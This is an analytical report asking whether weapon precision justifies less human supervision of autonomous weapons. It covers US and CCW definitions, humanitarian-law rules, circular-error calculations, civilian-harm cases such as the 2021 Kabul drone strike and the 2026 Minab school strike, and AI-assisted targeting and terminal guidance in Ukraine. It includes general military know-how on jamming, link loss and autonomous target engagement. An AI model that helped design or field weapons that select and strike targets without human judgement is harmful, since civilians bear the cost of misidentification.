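# Autonomous weapons: does precision justify less human supervision?

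## The claim to be judged: distance, precision and the human operator

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. People who defend military robots, autonomous or not, usually argue that the robots let a force strike from standoff (a distance that keeps its own people out of the enemy's reach) and that they strike precisely (close to the aim point). Some defenders go on to argue that a precise weapon needs less human supervision, which is the claim to be judged here.

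The Altius, a drone built by the American company Anduril, illustrates the claim. Its software recognises and tracks targets, and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, it can run an entire mission by itself. In an invented scene, the software has found something it classes as an armoured vehicle on a road outside a village.

The drone can show the vehicle to an operator and strike only if the operator approves, which is roughly the practice Anduril's chief executive described in a 2023 interview. The crew could instead let it strike unless the operator calls it off, which fits the company's marketing phrase "operator on the loop". Or they could launch it into the area and not intervene again. Just Security gives no example of anyone using an Altius this last way, but the drone's abilities seem to allow it.

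The final dive onto the vehicle is equally accurate in all three cases, but the cases differ in who decided that the vehicle was a target and in what happens when the operator is distracted or cut off.

### Who picks the target

The most quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Older quotations have "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the meaning is the same. Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, designed so that an operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only "individual targets or specific target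 groups that have been selected by an operator". President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), so anyone quoting these definitions should check which text is in force.

The directive interprets the word "selected" strictly. An operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the weapon to find it. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group, so a drone sent to attack any tank of a certain model is working as an autonomous weapon. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm of drones sets off to attack a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the operator's original choice still covers each tank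 the swarm then searches for. Homing missiles that lock on after launch raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The directive classes them as semi-autonomous, but relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen targets are in front of the seeker when it switches on.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a human in, on or out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these, in order, to the American categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) instead calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which both shoot down incoming fire, as out of the loop, on the ground that people are so much worse than the machine at monitoring and reacting. Under the directive, a system that an operator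 can halt in time would be operator-supervised. Because usage varies, a weapon that a ministry or manufacturer calls "semi-autonomous" may be able to strike something that no person chose.

Remote control is different from autonomy. The directive defines a remotely operated platform as one "actively controlled by an operator who is not physically on the platform", a definition based on where the operator is, not on who picks the target. A drone pilot on another continent can pick every target herself, while a Phalanx can pick incoming missiles on its own with sailors standing a few metres away. Some operations combine remote control with autonomy. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone could identify and prioritise targets and could adjust the flight path after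 the radio signal dropped, according to Just Security.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a weapon is acting autonomously or under human control, since the same airframe could fit either description. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone hunting down convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator, and some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

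### Why states have no settled definition

The directive binds only the department that issued it. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, but for nearly all that time they had no common definition. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group finished its work, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the treaty's 128 parties had agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons. The wording, as reported in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), largely follows the American definition and adds that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

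This characterisation comes from an expert report and appears in no treaty. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference gave states two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). As late as August, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging governments in a working paper not to weaken the wording or reduce its scope (ICRC, 2026).

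Agreement has been slow largely because a definition decides whose weapons the rules will cover. Lundgren and Wood give the example of the British defence ministry, which in 2017 reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly anything meets that test, so the ministry could say that it had no such weapons and did not intend to develop any. The American wording is so broad that it covers missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles that armed forces have used for decades, and even landmines, which the directive has to exclude by name. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed a third definition in 2022, which requires that the weapon be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites itself, because nobody could test it properly, so this definition would decide the legal question in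 advance. Even the word "lethal" is difficult to apply, because a system built to destroy only objects can kill people when the debris falls on a town.

The lack of a treaty definition matters less than it may seem when judging a particular weapon. The expert group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets in advance. The American rule about target types does the same, and the Altius left alone over the village is an autonomous weapon under either text.

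### The law that applies to every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules come up constantly, and their main written source is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from fighters and military objectives, and to aim only at the latter. A weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective is unlawful in itself.

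*Proportionality* applies once the target is lawful. The attack is still forbidden if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law has no formula for weighing the two, and whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the result.

*Precautions* require the people who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so forces with better equipment can be required to do more.

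Precision helps most clearly with proportionality, because a weapon that lands where its users send it does less damage to nearby buildings. It helps with distinction only if a person or a machine has already picked the right target.

### How the two reasons became familiar

Guided bombs led people to associate accuracy with restraint. In 1972 American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which had survived years of raids with mostly unguided bombs. During the 1991 Gulf War, military briefers showed television audiences film of guided bombs hitting single buildings, although most of the bombs used in that war were unguided. Crews dropping guided bombs still had to fly within reach of the enemy's defences.

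The armed Predator drone, which the United States first used in Afghanistan in 2001, removed the crew from the aircraft. From a distant ground station, they could watch a place for hours and then fire a guided missile. The drone combined distance with precision, and a person still chose each target.

Loitering munitions, armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target, have not become steadily more autonomous over time. Israel's Harpy was finding and attacking enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition. In early versions of the Switchblade 600, a much later American munition, the operator largely piloted the weapon and handed over control only for the final dive. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can perceive, select and attack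 targets with no operator involved. The Harpy and the V2U differ mostly in their targets. A radar emits a signal that few civilian objects share, whereas a vehicle or a person has to be told apart from others that look much the same.

### What distance does to supervision

Distance can make an operator more careful. A pilot who is under fire and short of fuel has seconds to decide and may die if she waits, whereas an operator at a ground station risks only a machine. The operator can let a doubtful target go, keep watching to see whether children come out of the building, or ask a colleague or a lawyer to look at the picture. She also has little reason to fire early in self-defence, which excuses many quick decisions in war. But a small munition with a nearly flat battery cannot wait for long, and its operator may feel that she should hit something with it, since it will be lost anyway.

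But the same operator knows only what the sensors send her. The camera may show a narrow patch of ground at poor resolution, and if the link lags, a moving car is no longer where the image shows it. The enemy can also attack the link. The directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of weapon failure.

Somebody has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses its link. It can break off the attack, continue against a target the operator has already chosen, as the Switchblade 600 could, or look for a target of its own. In the last case it becomes an autonomous weapon, even if it was not one at take-off. The 2012 version of the directive, which the Department of Defense has since replaced, expressly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a system with a lost or degraded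 link would not select new targets. Under the more general 2023 version, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must end it or get further input from an operator, and a drone with no link can only end it.

Jamming is therefore one of the main military arguments for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service notes that some believe autonomous weapons would allow operations where communications are degraded or denied and traditional systems may not work. Distance gives an operator time to think, but it also makes the weapon depend on a communications link, and the weakness of that link becomes a reason to remove the operator.

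### Two conclusions from the same precision

The argument for less supervision goes roughly as follows:

1. People supervise weapons in order to prevent harm to those who are not targets.
2. A precise weapon does less of that harm.
3. Supervision has costs: it takes time and trained staff, and it needs a link that the enemy can jam.
4. So the more precise the weapon, the less supervision is worth its cost.

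The second premise has some official support. In a 2018 white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automated functions can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". Those functions include identifying and selecting targets as well as steering towards them. If the software identifies targets better than people do, that is a strong reason to trust it, but this needs its own evidence because identifying a target is different from landing close to an aim point. US policy does not draw the full conclusion either. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that varies with the situation and does not require a person to approve each attack.

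The argument from precision is often made alongside an argument from speed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The revision envisages a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them "with human monitoring", and says that the pace of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Speed may be a good reason for less supervision in some settings, such as missile defence, but it is a separate reason from precision, and a reviewer should not count evidence for one as evidence for the other.

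Precision can also be an argument for closer human supervision. When bombs scatter, some of the harm to civilians is beyond anyone's control, however carefully the crew chose the target. With a precise weapon, more of the remaining harm depends on that choice, so checking it does more good. The argument also draws on the legal duty of precautions, which requires attackers to do what is feasible. A drone that can circle, send back pictures and abort an attack allows checks that were never feasible for an artillery crew, so on this view the attacker must carry them out.

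Some governments resist that last step. Turkey told the CCW's expert group, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and do not call for constant direct human control. The argument also shows only that a supervisor with a clear picture and a working link should use them. It doesn't settle what a force may do when the enemy has jammed the link.

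Neither conclusion follows from precision alone. The case for less supervision needs the machine to choose targets at least as well as a supervised one would, and the case for more needs a supervisor who can see and act in time to make a difference. Both are matters of fact about a given weapon in a given place. Anyone judging the claim has to settle them before turning to the moral and legal arguments, which suggests taking the questions in this order:

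1. What does the claimed precision measure: the distance from the aim point, or how often the weapon strikes the right thing?
2. Does the machine recognise its targets in the conditions where its users will send it, against an enemy who is trying to fool it?
3. What can the supervisor see, how long does she have, and can she still stop the attack?
4. If nobody will approve each attack, what limits on target type, area, time and number of attacks does the force fix before launch?
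5. If the machine proves more accurate than people, is that enough to replace a person's judgement about killing?
6. What do the rules of the country that fields the weapon require, and who has to sign?
7. What do international rules require now, and what would the proposals before states add?

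## Separate hitting the aim point from striking the right target

The standard measure of a weapon's precision is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. It doesn't measure whether the weapon's users chose the right target. If a weapon has a CEP of 5 metres, half its shots land within 5 metres of the aim point, whether its users aimed at an empty field or a school.

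How many civilians a low CEP spares depends on what else goes wrong in an attack. We can calculate part of this effect, but we have to judge the rest from the record of precise weapons in recent wars, where people chose or approved the targets.

### From the CEP to the chance of a hit

The usual calculation assumes that shots scatter around the aim point in a circular normal spread. They fall equally in every direction, lie thickest at the aim point and thin out with distance. If σ is the standard deviation of the miss along any one axis, the chance that a shot lands farther away than a distance R is e^(−R²/2σ²). When R equals the CEP, that chance is one half by definition. This fixes σ and leaves a formula that needs only the CEP:

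chance of landing within R = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

If a weapon has a CEP of 5 metres and must land within 10 metres of its target to destroy it, R/CEP is 2 and its square is 4. (The numbers in this and the following worked examples are invented.) The chance of landing too far away is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, which leaves a 94% chance of hitting. The chance of landing within 15 metres is 99.8%.

Real weapons can miss by hundreds of metres far more often than the formula's normal distribution predicts, because their guidance fails or they follow a false satellite signal. These misses hardly affect the CEP, because it is a median. A weapon that sent 40 of every 100 shots into the next village could still have a CEP of 5 metres, as long as 50 of the others landed within 5 metres of the aim point. A reviewer should ask how many trial shots went badly astray and whether anyone was jamming the weapon during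 the trials.

### When the aim point is in the wrong place

The 94% figure also holds only if the target is at the aim point. Often the force knows only roughly where the target is, because a sensor measured its position imperfectly or the target has moved since. Target location error is the distance between where the force thinks the target is and where it actually is.

Suppose the weapon flies to fixed coordinates whose median location error is 20 metres. If these errors also follow a circular normal distribution and are independent of the weapon's own errors, the combined median error is √(5² + 20²), or about 20.6 metres. With 20.6 in place of 5, the formula gives a 15% chance of landing within 10 metres of the target.

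A more accurate weapon would hardly help, since even one that never missed its aim point would have only a 16% chance. Keeping the original weapon but halving the location error to 10 metres would raise the chance to 43%. The original weapon's advertised CEP of 5 metres would be correct with either location error.

Many weapons avoid most of this error through terminal guidance, steering during the last part of the flight. The Altius above the village doesn't need the armoured vehicle's exact coordinates if its sensors can track the vehicle, even when it moves. But the weapon will follow whatever it has locked on to. Terminal guidance therefore reduces the risk of striking the wrong place, but makes the result depend more on whether the operator or the software has identified the target correctly.

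### When the target is the wrong thing

Misidentification means taking a civilian person or object for a lawful target. Its effect on the result is easy to work out if the chance of a hit is the same whether or not the identification is correct:

chance of striking the right target = chance of correct identification × chance of a hit

Suppose a force attacks 100 vehicles it has identified as enemy armour. Eighty are enemy armour and 20 are civilian lorries, and 94% of the shots hit what the force aimed at. The force can fund either better aim or better identification.

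| | Armoured vehicles hit | Civilian lorries hit | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct identification, 94% hits | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Hits raised to 99% | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Identification raised to 95% | 89 | 5 | 6 |

The weapon destroys four more armoured vehicles with better aim and fourteen more with better identification. Better aim also destroys one more lorry, because the weapon is just as accurate against a lorry as against a tank. A force that counted only hits on the aim point would record the extra lorry as an improvement.

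Location error can limit results more than identification does. With the 20-metre location error, only 15% of shots would hit, and the force would destroy about 12 armoured vehicles in 100 attacks. Raising identification to 95% would increase that to 14, while halving the location error would increase it to 34. A reviewer needs to know all the factors to decide which improvement is worth having, and a manufacturer's CEP covers only one.

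### Blast

The CEP also leaves out what the warhead does after it lands. If fragments can kill at 40 metres, a family 30 metres from the aim point is in danger even when the weapon hits that point exactly.

Warhead size and accuracy can partly substitute for each other. In the formula, R can stand for the distance at which the warhead still destroys its target. A force with the 20-metre location error could therefore use a warhead that destroys its target from 40 metres away instead of 10, and its chance of success would rise from 15% back to 93%. The area in which people are likely to die would grow sixteenfold, from about 300 square metres to about 5,000.

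The best humanitarian argument for precision is probably that forces that can strike close to a target need less explosive, but they still have to choose smaller warheads. American drones long relied on the Hellfire, a missile originally meant for helicopters attacking tanks. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016), in *Rethinking the Drone War*, see its long use partly as a sign of how slowly armed forces sometimes develop ways to reduce civilian casualties.

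### Drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan

The most quoted test of the idea that precise weapons spare civilians is a 2013 study for the US military by Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, an American research organisation that works largely for the Navy and Marine Corps. Lewis compared drone and manned aircraft attacks in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, using what Airwars describes as "classified US military data". CNA reports that drone engagements were ten times more likely to result in civilian casualties than those by manned aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for a long time and have a whole team to study the pictures.

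Lewis's figure is the chance that any one engagement harms civilians, and it does not measure total deaths. When an attack did harm civilians, the number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft, according to a summary of the study quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. Some press reports turned the figure into a larger claim. Reason's *New Study Finds That Drones Kill 10 Times More Civilians* reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian deaths.

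Manned aircraft probably still caused more incidents of civilian harm in total. In 2011 drones accounted for only 294 of 5,409 weapon releases in Afghanistan, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. If every release counted as one engagement, and drones were ten times as likely to harm civilians in each engagement, they would have caused a little over half as many such incidents as manned aircraft did. The estimate is rough because one engagement can involve several releases and the periods don't match exactly.

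The study's underlying counts are secret, so readers outside the US military can't tell how many incidents the ratio rests on. Jets and drones may also have had different jobs. Jets often supported troops who were already under fire and could point out the enemy, whereas drone crews may more often have had to judge suspicious behaviour from above. The study period also followed General Stanley McChrystal's measures to reduce civilian casualties from air operations (Geographical Imaginations, *drones and civilian casualties in afghanistan*, 2013), which may not have affected every crew equally.

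Drone strikes and strikes by manned aircraft are also hard to separate, because drones regularly supplied the pictures for manned strikes. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a Predator crew watched two civilian vehicles and thought the people in them were preparing to attack American special forces nearby. When a third vehicle joined them, the crew assumed it was an enemy vehicle too because it was with the other two. A helicopter then fired on all three, killing or wounding dozens of civilians. In a table of strikes by aircraft type, these casualties would be counted under helicopters, although the mistake began with the drone crew.

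For these reasons, the tenfold ratio is poor evidence that using a drone makes mistakes more likely, but it is much better evidence against the common description of drone strikes as inherently surgical. If the aircraft itself kept civilian harm low, drones should have done at least as well as jets, even with a somewhat harder mix of targets. CNA attributes the difference to the rest of the targeting process, including planning and training.

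### How mistaken identity disappears from the record

Lewis and Vavrichek write that misidentification lay behind most of the incidents in Afghanistan in which American or allied forces harmed civilians. Farmers digging drainage ditches died because they seemed to be planting bombs. Others were carrying tools that looked like weapons, or were close to real fighters and seemed to belong to them. A smaller CEP would not have saved anyone the crews deliberately aimed at.

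These mistakes are also hard to count, because a crew that kills a civilian it believes to be a fighter reports a dead fighter. On 5 July 2008, American aircraft struck a group of people walking to a wedding in Deh Bala district. A military spokesman said the missiles had hit militants, but an American inquiry later confirmed dozens of civilian casualties. After strikes in Farah province in May 2009, American troops inspected the damage close to them, but they feared for their safety and did not inspect the compounds hit in the village. Commanders at first blamed the Taliban for the deaths.

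This affects how far a reviewer can trust official figures on precision. In 2011 John Brennan, then a White House adviser, said that drone strikes had not caused a "single collateral death" in ten months, and credited the precision of American capabilities. Lewis and Vavrichek think the government probably did not know the drone campaign's true toll, since it mostly assessed the results from the air. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. But press reports at the time described an American practice of counting every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved otherwise. Under such a rule, a civilian man killed by mistake would be recorded as a combatant, which would make the strikes look more precise.

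The New York Times found the same weakness in records of the air war against Islamic State. Its *Civilian Casualty Files* (2021) drew on more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, and on reporters' visits to dozens of the sites. The Pentagon had attributed only about 4% of its cases to misidentification. At the sites they visited, the reporters found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

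Even 17% is far below the majority that Lewis found in Afghanistan. The difference may come partly from the kind of war, since crews in Iraq and Syria struck many buildings in towns. In many cases they hit the building they intended to hit, which may have been a lawful target, but did not know that families were inside. So identifying the target correctly is not enough either, because somebody also has to check who else is within reach of the blast.

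### Kabul, August 2021

The best-known misidentification of this kind followed hours of careful watching. On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla.

On 29 August, drone crews spotted a white Corolla at a building they associated with Islamic State's Afghan branch and followed it around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. He was giving colleagues lifts and collecting water in containers, which the people watching took for explosives. Each stop seemed to confirm what they already believed. When Ahmadi drove into the courtyard of his home near the airport, the commander approved the strike, and a single Hellfire missile hit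 the car.

The Pentagon at first said it had prevented an imminent attack, and pointed to a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried bombs. Reporters traced Ahmadi's day through security cameras and interviews. On 17 September the military admitted that the strike had been a mistake. It killed ten civilians (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026), including seven children.

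The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks), and communication breakdowns. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before launch, though he said a viewer could easily miss it. Among other changes, he recommended that someone in the strike cell be assigned to challenge the prevailing view.

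The missile worked as its makers promised. The crew operated from a safe distance, watched the target for a long time and had a person approve the attack. According to the usual argument for drones, all of this should help. But the crew had no reliable way to tell an aid worker's errands from a bomber's.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. The Los Angeles Times carried the report in September. In their telling, the steps were these:

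1. Years earlier, American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound. The school stands on land that was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.
2. By 2017, to judge from commercial satellite images, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
3. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that had no connection to the main database used for targeting.
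4. Before the war, the administration demanded an overwhelming first attack. American forces would strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and planners had less time to complete the list.
5. The school, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went with other possible targets into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. It came out among the targets recommended for the first day.
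6. The site then passed through the remaining stages of review, in which analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally take part. No member of the military's civilian-harm teams looked at it.

So the missiles hit the school building and its grounds because the school was on the target list, not because they missed the base next door.

Sources give different death tolls. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Earlier figures were higher. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 in March, and Iranian officials at the time claimed between 168 and 180, according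 to *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News, 2026). "More than 150" is a safe figure, and the prosecutor's count is the most detailed, but in these reports the United States has not confirmed a toll of its own.

AI's role is less certain than many headlines suggest. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders, and there is fairly good evidence that it helped prepare the target list. Work that used to take staff hours took several minutes. The officials also said that some personnel relied too heavily on the software because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

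The false label came from old intelligence that people had failed to correct for years. None of these accounts describes an AI system looking at the school and mistaking it for a military building. A Pentagon official, quoted by NDTV in a report on the targeting doctrine of April 2026, said that the department's AI systems "do not autonomously select or strike targets". AI may well have moved the false entry through the process faster, but it is unknown whether a slower review would have caught the mistake.

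The official findings remain unpublished. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target. Such verification is part of the legal duty of precautions, and the accuracy of the missiles is no defence against a breach of that duty.

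### Would a machine have done better?

A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that people made the mistakes in Kabul and Minab, so the mistakes are evidence against human judgement and perhaps in favour of machines.

Eight hours of human attention did not save Ahmadi's family, so the argument has some force. But a machine would have needed information that the people also lacked. Software could have recognised a white Corolla every time and still been wrong about the driver. In Minab, an autonomous missile using the same database would have flown to the same school. Better recognition helps when people overlook evidence that is in the picture, but it helps much less when the decisive fact is a person's intention or is stored in a system that nobody has connected to the targeting database.

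The Minab strike suggests that AI could help check targets. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggested automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check might have found the football pitch. That is a reason to give better warnings to the people who approve targets, but somebody would still have to act on the warnings.

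### Does precision lead to more strikes?

Precise weapons may also lead governments to order more strikes, which the political scientist Cronin calls the "precision paradox". When commanders expect a weapon to do little damage around the target, they can approve attacks in crowded places that they would have refused with cruder bombs. Total harm can then rise even if each strike does less harm than before. If a new weapon halves the expected deaths per strike and a government then orders three times as many strikes, expected deaths rise by half.

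Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in the preface to Article 36's *Humanitarian impact of drones* (2017) that a single missile from a drone is hard to distinguish in principle from the same missile fired by a jet. He was concerned instead about the wider turn to remote-controlled force. A reviewer who approves a weapon one strike at a time can miss that change.

The battle of Raqqa shows how much destruction a force can cause with accurate weapons. In 2017 an American-led coalition drove Islamic State from the Syrian city, using guided weapons in almost all its air strikes. In a 2022 study, the research organisation RAND cited estimates that 60 to 80% of the city was uninhabitable afterwards. Amnesty International and Airwars counted more than 1,600 civilian deaths. American artillery also fired tens of thousands of shells, and Islamic State mined buildings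 and kept residents from leaving. Precision weapons therefore weren't responsible for all the harm, but their accuracy plainly didn't keep the total low.

Evidence against the paradox shows that harm per strike can fall considerably when armed forces work to reduce it. In Afghanistan, commanders began tracking every incident in which their forces harmed civilians and looking for the causes. An analysis of air operations led to new orders in 2010, and the incidents that still occurred afterward were less deadly. Ground troops also inspected the results of strikes when they could, because checks from the air missed many civilian victims.

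American drone strikes in Pakistan are the best test of both claims, because independent groups recorded them over a decade. Lewis used counts from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British media organisation, and the New America Foundation, an American think tank. According to the Bureau, 64% of strikes before 2008 killed civilians. The share fell to 34% in 2008 and 2009, and to about 13% from 2010 onwards. It was below 10% in 2013.

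The counts come largely from news reports about an area that journalists could seldom enter, so the true rates may be higher. They also depend on how one classifies victims of unknown status. Counting them as civilians, as the law on doubtful cases suggests, raises the New America Foundation's minimum for the decade from 258 civilian deaths to 456. With that correction, the two sources agree closely, and both show a steep fall.

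Better aim is unlikely to explain most of it. Drones used the Hellfire for much of the campaign, and nothing in the data suggests that the missile became five times as accurate. Lewis attributes low civilian harm to the whole process around a strike, including training, intelligence, inspecting results and learning from mistakes. His data can't show how much each measure helped, and choosing easier targets may also have contributed.

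But the Pakistan figures also support part of the paradox. There were very few strikes before 2008, and the annual number then rose sharply to a peak in 2010. Over the whole decade the Bureau counted 75 strikes that killed civilians. Most of these must have come after 2007, when the average strike was already becoming safer. The figures show that a government can truthfully report falling harm per strike while the number of harmful strikes goes up. They don't show whether precision caused the increase in strikes, since the United States also had political and military reasons to expand the campaign.

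A claim about precision should therefore state the harm per strike, the expected number of strikes, and the measures that keep harm per strike down. A military can drop those measures much faster than a weapon loses its accuracy. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon built up teams to map where civilians were and propose less dangerous ways to attack. By the time of the Minab strike, according to the Los Angeles Times, Hegseth had cut staff across several of these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command, which carried out the attack, had gone from ten people on its team to one.

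## Test whether the machine recognises its targets

In Kabul, Minab and Raqqa, people chose or approved the targets. Some drones in Ukraine now do part of that work themselves, and the war there provides the strongest argument that autonomy makes weapons more precise. That argument is strong for steering a drone onto a target that a pilot has picked, but there is much less evidence that software can pick the target itself. The hit rates people usually quote in its favour don't measure that ability.

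### Finishing the attack when the link fails

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot wearing video goggles watches the drone's camera feed and steers the drone into the target. The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and portable Russian jammers can drown it out within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, according to Kateryna Bondar's 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Even when the link works, the picture can arrive two to three seconds late, during which a lorry doing 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

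Jajcay (2025), a Slovak volunteer who served for six months on a Ukrainian drone team, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* that enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. When pilots expected to lose the signal near the ground, they sometimes climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped that its momentum would carry it there. This often wasn't accurate enough to hit a doorway or a window.

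Terminal guidance deals with this problem by letting the pilot lock on to the target from outside the jammer's reach, after which software on the drone steers the rest of the way. One widely used module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), which relays reporting by Le Monde. On a newer drone with the same module, the pilot can lock on from up to a kilometre away.

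A drone that loses contact with its pilot comes down wherever its momentum takes it, possibly on a house. Software that keeps it on the pilot's chosen target can therefore spare civilians as well as save drones. That benefit would be lost under a rule that banned software from steering after the link fails.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

The most quoted figures in this debate come from Bondar's report, which puts the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20% without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80% with it. She supports them by saying that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. She cites no count of flights, and she uses the same figures for tanks, trenches and moving lorries.

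The report's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" fits only if the starting rate was about 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. The report says elsewhere that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time and that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. A rise to 75% would still be worthwhile for a pilot who already hits half the time, but it would mean only 50% more hits.

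DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) makes a similar claim, of an increase from 20% to 80%, and traces it to preliminary data from one brigade using The Fourth Law's module. The two claims may share an origin.

Jajcay's count gives a rough check on the claimed 70 to 80%. His team hit the intended target in 43% of sorties, where a hit meant that the drone reached the target, identified it correctly and exploded. If terminal guidance had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming, and all of those had hit, the rate would have been 74%. The claimed figure therefore isn't absurd, but 74% is a ceiling, because some of the saved drones would have failed for other reasons, such as the warhead not exploding at the target, which happened in about a tenth of sorties.

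The same count also shows how easily someone could exaggerate the gain. Jajcay's success rate was 43%, but it fell to between 20 and 30% if he included missions that the team had turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Someone could therefore report up to twice the success rate, without any more hits, by counting the refused missions before fitting a new module and leaving them out afterwards.

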